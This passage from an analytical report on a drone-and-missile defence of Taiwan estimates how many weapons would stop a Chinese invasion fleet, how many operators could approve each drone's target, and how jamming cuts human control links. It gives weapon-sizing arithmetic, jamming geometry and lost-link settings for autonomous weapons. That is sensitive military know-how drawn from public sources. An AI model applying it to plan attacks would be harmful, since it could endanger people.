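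The authors based the chances in the table on judgment, not test results, and call the sum a basic calculation. They also argue that drones and missiles work better together, because ships busy with the first wave will be out of position for the next. But the calculation only adds the two results, so either the Harpoons' even chance of getting through already allows for this help, or the raid would do somewhat better than ten ships.

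The Falklands War of 1982 provides a small check on the Harpoon figure. Argentina sank two British ships with its five air-launched Exocets, which are French anti-ship missiles, and badly damaged a third ship with a sixth Exocet fired from a truck. That is one ship sunk or badly damaged for every two missiles, about three times the rate that Pettyjohn and Campbell give the Harpoon. Six shots are a small sample, and a modern Chinese fleet would have far better defences, but the result at least suggests that their estimate for missiles isn't wildly optimistic. The comparison doesn't apply to the drones, which carry smaller warheads and fly much more slowly.

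### Why later raids would differ from the first

Seven raids would damage 70 ships only if the seventh met the same fleet as the first, and it wouldn't.

By then, many of the ships would already be damaged. If damaged ships stay where they are and the weapons can't distinguish them from undamaged ones, each raid wastes more of its hits than the one before. Starting with 140 ships, it would then take about nine raids, or 1,350 weapons, to damage 70.

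Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that Chinese crews with little time to tell a decoy from a missile will fire interceptors at everything. Once the interceptors run low, more weapons get through. If the chance of getting through rose from one in two to three in four, each raid would damage about 15 ships, and five raids would be enough to stop the crossing. If Chinese jamming and decoys cut the chance to one in four, each raid would damage about five ships, and the total needed would rise to roughly 2,000 weapons.

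The fleet would try hard to cause that second outcome. Chinese militia boats would probably carry false radio signals, heat sources and corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that return a strong radar echo. A drone that attacks whatever its seeker picks up will sometimes hit a small boat disguised as a landing ship. Defences also improve during a war. An earlier CNAS report, quoted by FlightGlobal, calls Ukraine a cautionary tale because Russia adapted quickly to each new Ukrainian method and then built drones in quantities that Ukraine couldn't match.

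The defenders would also lose launchers. Pettyjohn and Campbell think China's air force could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to search for launchers. So some weapons would never be launched, and some raids would be smaller or later than planned.

A person with a good picture of the battle could reduce the number of weapons needed. Half of the hits in the calculation fall on ships that another weapon has already hit, because nobody is assigning targets. If an operator, or software with a working network, assigned each weapon a different ship, the same raid might damage nearly 20 ships. So there is a military reason, apart from law or ethics, to keep control over the choice of targets. Jamming would deprive the defenders of both this benefit and oversight.

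### How other estimates compare

RAND's 2015 comparison of American and Chinese forces, as summarised by Defense News, estimated that American forces would destroy 40 per cent of China's amphibious ships in a seven-day campaign, largely with submarines, aircraft and surface ships. If the fleet had 100 amphibious ships, that would be 40 ships, or about six a day. RAND expected losses on that scale to wreck the organisation of a landing force.

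At 15 weapons per ship, damaging 40 ships would take 600 weapons. But the RAND figure covers only amphibious ships, and the weapons in Pettyjohn and Campbell's outer layer attack whatever they meet. Suppose the Strait held 100 amphibious ships and all 140 escorts, and the weapons hit each kind in proportion to its numbers. Damaging 40 amphibious ships would then mean damaging 96 ships in all, which would take about 1,440 weapons. Every ferry, decoy and militia boat added to the fleet would raise the total. Weapons that could reliably pick out the amphibious ships would need fewer attacks, so people would have fewer decisions to make.

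The two studies also count damage differently. RAND's estimate covers only ships destroyed, while Pettyjohn and Campbell include ships temporarily disabled, which they think is enough. Because the ships must cross repeatedly, losing some for several days can stall the invasion, and a hit in the first wave helps more than a later one. The Falklands War partly supports this. Argentine pilots sank or damaged 16 of the 33 British warships, and air attacks also forced some ships to leave before they had unloaded. The British also lost the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned merchant ship that carried all but one of the heavy-lift helicopters meant for the troops ashore.

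The weapons in RAND's campaign would be much easier to supervise. A submarine crew fires a few heavy torpedoes at ships it has chosen, and nobody has to watch a hundred weapons at once. Doshi and colleagues still consider undersea warfare a particular American strength, although the RAND estimate is now eleven years old and China was already improving its anti-submarine forces when RAND published it. If submarines could sink most of the invasion fleet, hellscape would need fewer drones and its operators would have more time for each. But Doshi and colleagues argue that the older weapons can't provide enough firepower within two years because industry can't build them fast enough.

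### Attacks per minute

Pettyjohn and Campbell don't say how long their raid would take to arrive. Ten minutes is a plausible illustrative figure, since the weapons are meant to arrive together. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest salvos of 15 to 20 drones against points along a column of landing craft in the middle layer. Applying that number to every craft on the final run is a further assumption, and the number is probably too high. The ship speeds in the table come from their endnotes, and the rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

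| Case | Weapons | Time | Rate of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed raid in the outer layer | 150 | 10 minutes | 15 a minute |
| Seven raids while the fleet covers the outer 40 km at 15 knots | 1,050 | 86 minutes | 12 a minute |
| Twenty landing craft on the final 5 km at 15 knots | 300 to 400 | About 10 minutes | 30 to 40 a minute |
| Twenty hovercraft on the final 5 km at 60 knots | 300 to 400 | 2.7 minutes | 110 to 150 a minute |
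| Seven raids' worth of weapons spread evenly over a month | 1,050 | 30 days | One every 41 minutes |

A few officers could manage the fight in the last row with time to spare. A commander could choose to fight that way, but it would waste the weapons, because a warship can deal with one slow drone every 41 minutes and would have time to rearm between attacks. The raids have to be fast to use up the ship's interceptors. In *Hellscape Taiwan*'s fictional account of a 2029 invasion (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), hundreds of drones mixed with decoys and missiles approach the fleet moments after underwater vehicles have blown up beneath the troop transports.

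The rates also depend on what counts as one decision. If an officer approves a whole salvo against each landing craft, attacking 20 craft in ten minutes takes two decisions a minute. If someone must approve each drone, it takes 30 or 40 a minute. Approving one craft at a time works on the final run, where operators can see the craft and agree on who attacks which. It doesn't work well in the outer layer, where each weapon finds its own ship, so there is no salvo to approve and a raid of 150 weapons could mean 150 separate choices.

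An officer could make some of those decisions earlier. A drone flying at 200 km/h needs 24 minutes to cover 80 km, while a Harpoon, which flies a little below the speed of sound, needs about six. For both to arrive together, the drones have to leave about 18 minutes before the missiles. Approving the weapons at launch would spread the decisions over those 18 minutes or longer. But a ship making 15 knots moves 11 km in 24 minutes, so the approval would still be out of date when the drone arrived, though less so than after a three-hour flight.

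Whether the first half of the premise holds depends on the layer. Attacks come fastest near the beach, but soldiers there can see their targets and each soldier can handle a few. Farther out, attacks come more slowly, but the conditions for control are worse. Whether 15 attacks a minute is too many also depends on how many drones one person can supervise and how many operators the plan can provide.

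### Do the stocks match the plan?

American drone stocks fall well short. Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of drones, but even if that meant 900, they would damage only 22 or 23 ships at the rate in Pettyjohn and Campbell's calculation.

LUCAS has a range of about 2,000 km and carries 50 to 150 kg, which weakens the objection that distance makes American drones too expensive. The 2,800 drones needed to damage 70 ships would cost $98 million at the current price, not including seekers suited to ships. So far the Pentagon has fielded LUCAS only in small numbers. Doshi and colleagues want the Pentagon to order large quantities immediately and split production among several manufacturers, as American shipyards did with cargo ships in the Second World War.

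A lack of money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Congress set aside at least $7.7 billion in its 2025 budget law to expand production of cheap precise weapons, and more than 90 per cent of the money for them was still unspent in August 2026. Doshi and colleagues are arguing for a position, and their study group included people from Anduril and Saronic, which make such weapons. But the group also included Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator, and the complaint about unspent money is a criticism of the Pentagon rather than an argument for any one company.

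The largest American drone order, a $1 billion programme called Gauntlets, is meant to buy 300,000 short-range drones and bring the price down to $2,300 each. These drones could fill Pettyjohn and Campbell's inner layers, but only if they were already on Taiwan when the war began, because they couldn't reach the Strait from American bases elsewhere. Some of those bases would also be under fire, since the Department of Defense says Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China.

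The war with Iran has also left the United States short of precision-guided munitions and interceptors, and rebuilding the stocks will take years. Missiles do three-quarters of the damage in the mixed raid, and without them, stopping each ship takes 40 weapons instead of 15.

Taiwan would run into the same problem. In 2020 the State Department approved the sale of 400 shore-launched Harpoons to Taiwan, which eight raids would use up. Taiwan also makes its own Hsiung Feng anti-ship missiles, and in 2025 it was reportedly spending $536 million on 232 more, enough for another four or five raids. After that, the defenders would have to rely on drones for most long-range attacks, and they would have lost their best means of keeping the number of attacks down.

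The bigger gap is in small drones. Taiwan can make 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month, according to CNAS's *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026). At 15 to 20 drones for each landing craft, Taiwan would use 3,000 to 4,000 drones against ten waves of 20 craft, or between a third and a half of a year's output. In February 2026 the Taiwanese government was proposing to buy more than 200,000 drones and over 1,000 uncrewed boats by 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. That would be enough for many landings if the weapons arrive in time and Taiwan trains people to use them. The United States had cleared the sale of just over 1,000 loitering munitions, and 720 of those were Switchblade 300s, small weapons designed mainly to attack troops.

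A shortage of weapons would shorten the battle but not slow the attacks. A commander with only 900 drones has even more reason to send them in large groups, because the fleet would shoot down small groups. Nine raids of 100 drones, each arriving over ten minutes, would total an hour and a half of attacks at ten drones a minute. The operators would have almost nothing to approve for the rest of Paparo's month.

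## How many drones one person can supervise

In a raid like the one Pettyjohn and Campbell describe, about fifteen weapons would reach the fleet every minute. Between raids the operators might have nothing to do for days. Whether they could approve or supervise the attacks depends on how long each decision takes and how many people share the work. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* says that with thousands of autonomous systems in action, human-in-the-loop oversight "becomes a mathematical impossibility", but it doesn't show the calculation. At the published rates of attack, a few dozen people would be enough in most cases. The armed forces could find that many, but it is much less certain that those people would be making real decisions.

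### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can run at an acceptable standard *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working well enough after its operator stops paying attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

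Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a drone needs one minute of attention and can then operate alone for nine, one person can run ten drones by attending to each in turn. A drone steered by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. Designers can raise fan-out by making the drone more independent or its controls quicker to use. They can also slow the drone down, since a slow drone takes longer to run into a problem. Olsen and Goodrich mention this as a reason not to pursue longer neglect times for their own sake, and over the Strait a slower drone would also be easier to shoot down.

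Several estimates put the number of robots one person can control at roughly seven to twelve. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that users in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* study, who searched an area with simulated robots, gained little from having more than about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit between eight and twelve. In *FleetScape* (2026), each inspection drone in a fleet needed its pilot's attention about once every 263 seconds. Taking over by hand after a collision warning or a loss of GPS lasted about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interruption lasted that long, one person could run about seven drones. The main experiment used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

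The formula's best-known weakness is that it leaves out waiting. It assumes the operator is free whenever a drone needs help, but two drones can need help at once, and an operator absorbed in one may not notice that another is in trouble. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of MIT course slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), divides a drone's waiting time into the time the operator spends working on its problem, the time it queues behind other drones, and the time before the operator notices it needs help.

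In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated the time drones spend waiting for their operator, and the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent under "management by exception", in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, although this should remove most of the queue. If the simple formula gives a capacity of ten drones, those losses would leave about three in the worst case and about six under management by exception.

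Supervising drones with a power to stop them is management by exception applied to weapons. Letting the drones act alone saves the operator much work, but the operator still has to notice which of them is about to do something wrong. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, finds that older formulas for how many robots one person can supervise are too optimistic, partly because they don't separate how long a robot can be left alone from how long a person chooses to leave it.

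### How many people a raid would need

Fan-out suits a patrol drone that keeps coming back for instructions. A one-way attack drone may need only one decision in its whole flight, when it has found a ship and somebody has to approve the attack. For that, a simpler formula works better:

People needed = decisions per minute × minutes per decision ÷ share of time a person can be kept busy

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of decisions in progress at any moment. Dividing by the last term allows for people being unable to make decisions back to back for long. The table is based on guesses that people can be busy 70 per cent of the time and that checking a picture and approving an attack takes a minute. The attack rates are the illustrative ones derived earlier from Pettyjohn and Campbell's scheme.

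| Case | Decisions a minute | Minutes each | People, if always busy | People, if 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed raid in the outer layer, one check per weapon | 15 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Twenty landing craft, one approval per craft | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Twenty landing craft, a target lock for each drone | 30 | 1 | 30 | 43 |
| Twenty landing craft, each drone flown by hand | 30 | 10 | 300 | 429 |
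| Twenty hovercraft, a target lock for each drone | 110 to 150 | 1 | 110 to 150 | 158 to 215 |

In the outer layer, 22 people could look at every weapon's target. Covering three eight-hour shifts would take 66, a small number compared with the crews of the ships the drones are supposed to spare. Fewer people may be needed, because the Harpoons in the raid take no orders in flight. After launch, operators could approve targets only for the 100 drones, and 15 people could do that.

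Near the beach, how operators control the drones matters more than how many drones there are. With a target lock, where software steers the drone once the operator has picked out a craft, each drone takes about a minute of an operator's time. If a pilot has to fly each one for ten minutes, the same attack needs ten times as many people. Ukraine's drone war is closer to having a pilot fly each drone. According to CSIS, a single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes a crew of three to six people, including someone to watch the sensors, an engineer for the explosive and a commander to make the decision. With 300 drones in the air, crews of that size would require 900 to 1,800 people for one wave of landing craft, unless the crews shared members.

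The volume of attacks alone doesn't rule out having a person approve each target. Defense One's claim about thousands of drones conflates the number in the air with the number that need a decision. Suppose a thousand drones are in flight for three hours, and each needs one minute of someone's attention. That is fewer than six decisions a minute, which eight people could handle. If all thousand find their targets in the same ten minutes, the rate rises to 100 a minute and the work takes 143 people. Thousands of drones arriving together would strain any plausible staff, but the published raids are much smaller than that.

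The calculation has a serious gap, though, because it uses averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) does the same arithmetic for one person supervising ten laboratory robots, and finds that the person would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that such averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once, or how long they would have to wait for it.

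A raid is designed so that its drones attack at the same time. If a drone's seeker finds a ship 10 km away, the operator has about three minutes before impact. If all 100 drones found ships within the same three minutes, rather than over ten, 22 people taking one minute per decision and never pausing could make 66 decisions, and 34 drones would get no answer in time. Answering all 100 would take 34 people, with nobody pausing or taking longer than a minute over a doubtful ship. If the seekers found their ships only 3 km out, the operators would have 54 seconds, and a one-minute decision would always come too late, no matter how many operators there were.

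Spacing the drones out would ease the load on the operators, but also on the ships' defences. Adding operators avoids that drawback, but each one needs a link good enough to carry a picture of the ship. They would also need training before the war, since a month-long campaign would leave little time for it once the fighting began.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The most ambitious experiment on the subject suggests that one person can supervise far more than eight or twelve robots. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, ran a programme called OFFSET to test whether small units could use swarms of robots in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one of the programme's two teams during the last field exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock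 town in Fort Campbell, and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and wheeled ground robots, most of them costing between $750 and $3,900, along with simulated ones that looked the same to the commander. The commander could not see the robots directly and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander launched a plan written in advance and then issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building, rather than steering robots. Software chose which robots would carry out the tactics. Interviewed for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compared this to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it to the defence.

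Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Every five seconds, a neural network turned the readings into a score from 0 to 100. They counted 60 or more as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores, about 3 per cent, reached that level. On 16 November one commander sent out 103 different vehicles in a single shift, some of them simulated.

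The commander's workload did not reliably rise with the number of robots. On that same day, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the commander hurried to keep every robot moving. About 16 per cent of the scores in that period showed overload. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots, and the share fell to under 5 per cent. The longest stretch of overload in the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, while the commander was trying to issue orders to about 30 simulated robots over a network that kept failing. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots under orders, and the scores stayed mostly normal.

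Dealing with individual robots wore the commanders out. One felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose the robots and had to pick them one by one, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. He also said "we were flying blind" during a period when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. At 200 km/h, an attack drone covers about 1.7 km in half a minute.

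OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group of robots, but weaker evidence that the person could check what each robot is about to attack. Objects in the town carried printed tags that the robots' software could look up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a landing ship or a ferry. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's work. They had no eye tracker that fit under the headset, so for visual workload they used average values from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. One commander ranked visual workload as the heaviest part of his job.

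The experiment had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed the batteries, watched for accidents and ran the computers that passed on the orders. Most importantly, the experiment measured the commanders' effort but not their mistakes, so a commander with a comfortable score may still have missed something.

Adams stressed in the interview that the spikes in workload lasted only three to five minutes and that the commanders never felt unable to continue. Such spikes are less worrying in a three-hour search of a town than in a ten-minute raid, where one would cover a third to a half of the attack and could easily fall in the three minutes when a drone's target was in view.

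*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on sudden changes in the number of drones, as would happen at the start of a raid. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and how hard the task had felt. Accuracy hardly changed when the next clip had two or four drones more or fewer. When the number changed by eight, accuracy dropped after every increase and improved after every decrease. One participant described feeling "stressed and panicked" when the number went up.

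The participants were online volunteers, not drone operators, and spotting a missing dot isn't the same as judging a target. Hunt and colleagues say software can do most of the kind of monitoring they tested. Still, an operator in a real raid might go from no drones to dozens, a much bigger jump than any in the experiment. The researchers suggest increasing the number in small steps, which conflicts with the military reason for having the drones arrive together.

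### Software that puts many drones under one order

OFFSET worked because one order could move many robots. When an operator has to instruct each robot separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the research, reports that steering robots by hand produced the highest workload, and that workload could stay the same as the swarm grew if the operator commanded the whole group.

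The Pentagon wants software, usually called *orchestration*, that would merge sensor reports, keep drones out of one another's way, and assign each of them a task. According to Defense One, Replicator never obtained a program that could run large swarms of different drones. DAWG has made the software a priority, and in 2026 it offered a prize for an "orchestrator" that would let one person direct many drones. The Pentagon also chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software into LUCAS. DAWG is testing orchestration tools with private firms. In March its director, Major General Marks (2026), told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its operators were stress-testing the technology "to define its operational limits", but he gave no figure for how many drones one of them could handle.

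CSIS doubts that the Americans are close. Manufacturers such as AeroVironment and Anduril each supply a control system for their own products. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon has made central to its efforts to connect its forces, was designed for intelligence and targeting rather than for running thousands of drones. An operator with several makes of drone might therefore have to use several programs at once, and each switch between them would use up part of the minute per decision. Ukraine has had more success with Delta, a battlefield map that volunteers started in 2016 and that now combines drone video, sensor reports and the positions of friendly drones. Ukrainian drone crews still need three to six people for each strike.

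Language models could make the orders easier to give. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots through such a model while sensors tracked their heart rate and sweat. The volunteers stayed fairly calm when the robots could carry out a task straight away. Their stress rose when a plan failed, for instance because something the robots needed was missing, and they had to give the model new instructions. The OFFSET commanders' workload also rose when they had to repair a plan, but hardly rose when they launched a prepared one. Commanders would probably have to repair plans often in a Taiwan Strait war, because a Chinese fleet would try to make them fail.

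Orchestration software saves time by letting each decision cover more, and how much human control is left depends on what the decision covers. An officer who sends fifteen drones against one landing craft visible on the screen loses no control by not approving each drone separately. If the officer instead orders a hundred drones to attack the landing ships in the northern half of the fleet, the software decides which ships those are and which drone goes where. A log of the battle would still show a human approval, but nobody has looked at the ships. In practice, the officer controls this attack through limits set beforehand, even if the order is still called approval.

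CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right, because the software would select the targets. The argument is strong here because a drone that only flies to an assigned ship can look semi-autonomous when considered alone, even though a program chose the ship.

### When supervision is only nominal

When drones attack unless a supervisor stops them, a shortage of supervisors doesn't delay the attack, but fewer targets get a human check. Suppose five people supervise the 100 drones of the mixed raid, and all the drones find their ships within the same three minutes. Each supervisor has time to look properly at three targets, so together they check 15, and the other 85 drones attack unchecked. If the supervisors instead divided their time equally among all the drones, they would have nine seconds for each.

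The supervisors would do better if software sent them the doubtful cases first. A clear picture of a large landing ship in the middle of the fleet might need only a glance, which would leave more time for a ship that might be a ferry. But this helps only if the software identifies the doubtful cases correctly, because a mistake it rates as near certain goes to the bottom of the list.

People also tend to accept what a machine tells them and stop looking for signs that it's wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This bias would be especially strong where the machine is nearly always right, since a supervisor who has watched it make fifty correct choices has little reason to question the next one. Long quiet periods have a similar effect. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) notes that people perform worse when they have too little to do as well as too much,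 because they fall "out of the loop" and lose track of what the system is doing. Operators in a campaign with an hour and a half of attacks spread over a month would face both problems, one right after the other.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of the aircraft's crew. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy radar-homing missile. The soldiers could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software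 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

Ten days later, on 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had again reported a missile that wasn't there. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had taught the operators to trust the software.

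The Tornado case weakens the case for relying on the staffing formula. The crew had a minute for one target, the most the table allows, and no raid of a hundred weapons to distract them. They were formally in control but still made the wrong decision, because almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to be checking. Their position was harder than a drone operator's in one respect, since they believed that a missile was coming at them and that waiting could kill them. An operator who hesitates over a drone loses, at worst, the drone and the chance to hit a ship, so it is more reasonable to ask drone operators to hold back when they are unsure.

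To use a veto well, a supervisor needs enough time to examine the target and some information that doesn't come from the drone's own classifier, such as a second sensor's view or a recent report of where the ferries are. The supervisor also needs commanders who won't punish a mistaken veto more harshly than a mistaken attack. Adding operators would solve only the shortage of time, and only if the drones' seekers find the ships early enough.

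A commander short of operators would be tempted to allow supervision instead of requiring approval. With five people and 100 drones, 85 drones that would otherwise never attack could then attack without a check. The change needs no new staff or equipment, and to an officer watching the landing ships approach, it would seem to restore most of the raid.

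## What jamming leaves of human control

Twenty-two people could check every target in the raid that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe if every weapon could send them a picture and receive an answer. The argument's third premise is that jamming and other damage would often cut the links that carry both. This premise is strongest under water and in the outer layer, 40 to 80 km from shore, and weakest in the last 5 km, where a soldier can usually choose the target before the signal fails.

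### The links and how each one fails

The simplest link is a direct radio signal between the operator's antenna and the drone. Radio waves that can carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. Engineers use a rule of thumb, with heights in metres:

Distance in km = 4.12 × (√height of the operator's antenna + √height of the drone)

From a hill 100 m high, an operator can reach a drone flying at 50 m out to about 70 km, and a boat with a 2 m mast out to about 47 km. From 1,000 m up a mountain, the range to the boat is 136 km. Taiwan has many mountains, so the horizon alone doesn't rule out a direct link to the outer layer. But a large antenna on a mountainside would be an obvious target for China's opening strikes.

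A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer near a drone can overpower a distant operator. If the operator is 80 km from the drone and a jamming ship is 5 km from it, the ship's signal arrives 256 times as strong as the operator's, assuming equal transmitters. Engineers can recover much of that difference with antennas that receive from one direction, or with signals that hop between frequencies so that the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. But a warship has more power available than a portable control station.

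Jamming can cut off an operator's orders to a drone without cutting off the images the drone sends back. A jammer near the fleet is close to the drone's receiver, so it drowns out the orders. The operator's receiver is about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so the jammer's only advantage there is its greater power. An operator might therefore watch a drone turn towards the wrong ship and be unable to stop it.

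A satellite link can reach a drone beyond the horizon. The signal travels several hundred kilometres and arrives weak, but an antenna that points upwards blocks much of the jamming from a ship at sea level. China could also attack the satellites, their ground stations or the networks that run them. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese jamming to make both satellite communications and GPS unavailable off the beaches. A drone that loses GPS and cannot determine its position can still take orders if its link to the operator works.

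In a *relay mesh*, each drone passes messages on to its neighbours. If two drones are 2 km apart and the jammer is 10 km away, the neighbour's signal arrives 25 times as strong as the jammer's, again assuming equal transmitters. So drones may stay in touch with one another even after jamming cuts their direct links to the operator. If one drone still has a link out, the mesh can connect the others to the operator through it.

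Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so underwater vehicles have to communicate by sound. Sound travels about 1.5 km a second in water, and a question sent over 30 km and its answer take 40 seconds in all. Sound also carries very little data. At an illustrative 1,000 bits a second, a 100-kilobyte picture would take more than 13 minutes to send. The vehicle could come up and raise an antenna, at the risk of giving itself away. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that small underwater vehicles on picket duty send short bursts giving the time and the fleet's position and direction. That would warn a commander that the fleet was coming, but it would be too little information for anyone to approve a target.

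The last kind of link is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools as it flies. Radio jamming doesn't affect it. *Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Force Logistics Recalculation as Electronic Warfare Countermeasures Fail*, an article on the minor trade site Robotics Press, puts the reach at 10 to 15 km. If that's about right, a soldier on the beach could use fibre drones to cover the final run to the beach and a little farther out. A boat could carry fibre drones farther from shore, but the boat would then need its own link.

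### Through the Strait by distance

The last column of this table is a judgment based on the geometry and on what Pettyjohn and Campbell expect of Chinese jamming. Nobody has published measurements that could replace it.

| Where the weapon is | Links it could use | Main threats to them | Can a person still choose the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 km | Direct radio, fibre | Small jammers on landing craft | Usually |
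| 5 to 40 km | Direct radio from high ground, relays | Warships' jammers | Sometimes |
| 40 to 80 km | Relay aircraft, satellites | Jammers on warships and aircraft, attacks on satellites | For some drones, unpredictably |
| On a flight of several hundred km from an American launcher | Satellites, relay aircraft | The same, for hours | Before launch, and later only if a link holds |
| Under water | Sound, or radio at the surface | Slow, thin signals | Rarely after launch |

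On the final run, the powerful Chinese jammers that work from a distance would be out of range, so Pettyjohn and Campbell worry mainly about smaller ones that the landing force may carry. If an operator is on the beach and a landing craft 5 km out carries a jammer as strong as the operator's radio, a drone halfway between them receives both signals at equal strength. When the drone is 500 m from the craft, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the operator's. The link therefore tends to fail near the end, by which time the operator has locked the drone onto the craft. At 100 km/h the last 500 m take 18 seconds, during which the operator can no longer call the drone off. This loss of control is small, because a person has already seen and chosen that particular craft.

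The outer layer is much harsher because aircraft and ships around the fleet would jam both navigation and communications. This is one reason the weapons in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan attack any ship they find there. The drone boats would follow planned routes and use their own cameras and radars to find and attack targets inside kill boxes.

Under the plan, a drone at 60,000 feet, 200 km east of Taiwan, would still have the whole Strait in view. This is consistent with the rule of thumb, which gives a reach of more than 550 km from that height. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose using such drones, or balloons, to spot the fleet, and the same aircraft could presumably carry a radio relay. But the relay would be roughly 400 km from the outer layer. If a jamming ship were 10 km from the attack drones and had the same transmitter as the relay, the relay's signal would be 1,600 times weaker than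 the jammer's, so the relay would need a very good antenna or a lot of power.

Human control of an underwater drone ends almost at launch. Pettyjohn and Campbell would have some of these drones count passing ships, as certain sea mines do, and let the first few go by to improve the chance of hitting a better target. Other drones would compare a ship's magnetic field or engine noise with stored signatures. The two expect underwater drones to make first contact with the fleet, so people might be least able to supervise the opening attacks of the battle.

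### What a cut-off weapon can do

Engineers have to decide before launch what a weapon will do when it loses its link. It can carry on, circle, go home, disable itself or attack.

If the operator locked the drone onto a landing craft before jamming cut the link, flying on completes an attack that a person approved. If nobody has chosen a target, flying on only brings the drone closer to the fleet, and it will soon need another instruction.

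Circling gives the link time to come back. A drone with the 2,000 km range of LUCAS, launched 600 km from the fleet and flying at 200 km/h, would have enough fuel to circle for about seven hours. It could circle well away from the ships, but it would then have to catch up with them after they had moved. Circling close by would give the escorts hours to shoot it down.

When jamming cuts the link, returning home suits a reusable boat or surveillance drone better than a one-way weapon, which isn't designed to land and would approach its own side's air defences carrying live explosives. The simplest safe choice is for the drone to disable itself by stopping its engine, ditching or sinking, but this lets a jammer stop the attack.

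The last setting lets a drone that has been cut off search for a target and attack it. Of the five, only this one makes a drone useful if no one had picked a ship for it before it lost contact. Its usefulness does not settle whether the Pentagon's rules allow it or whether commanders would order it.

A weapon can combine these settings and switch between them in flight. It also needs a timer to delay its response to a lost link, because radio links can drop out briefly. If the timer is very short, a brief dropout could make the drone ditch. If the drone takes three minutes to hit a ship after finding it, a three-minute timer will never run out before impact, so the safe setting will have no effect.

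Much of today's equipment doesn't offer such choices. In its 2026 paper on defining autonomy, CSIS calls the continuous link to the operator the one critical weakness that uncrewed systems share, and says most fall from the sky or drift off course without it.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The best numbers on jamming come from small drones over land. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that steering drones by software, instead of by a pilot over a radio link, raises their hit rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian units that once used eight or nine drones on a target can often manage with one or two. This is consistent with the hit rates, which imply an average of five to ten drones per hit with a pilot and fewer than one and a half with software.

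So about sixty of every hundred drones failed for reasons that the software removes. Jamming caused a large share of these failures, but CSIS also blames unskilled pilots, and the figures don't separate the two. The figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. CSIS also says the software's aim is fairly loose, and users expect it to hit within a reasonable radius rather than at an exact point. That is good enough for a landing craft, which is bigger than a tank, but may not be enough to disable a large ship.

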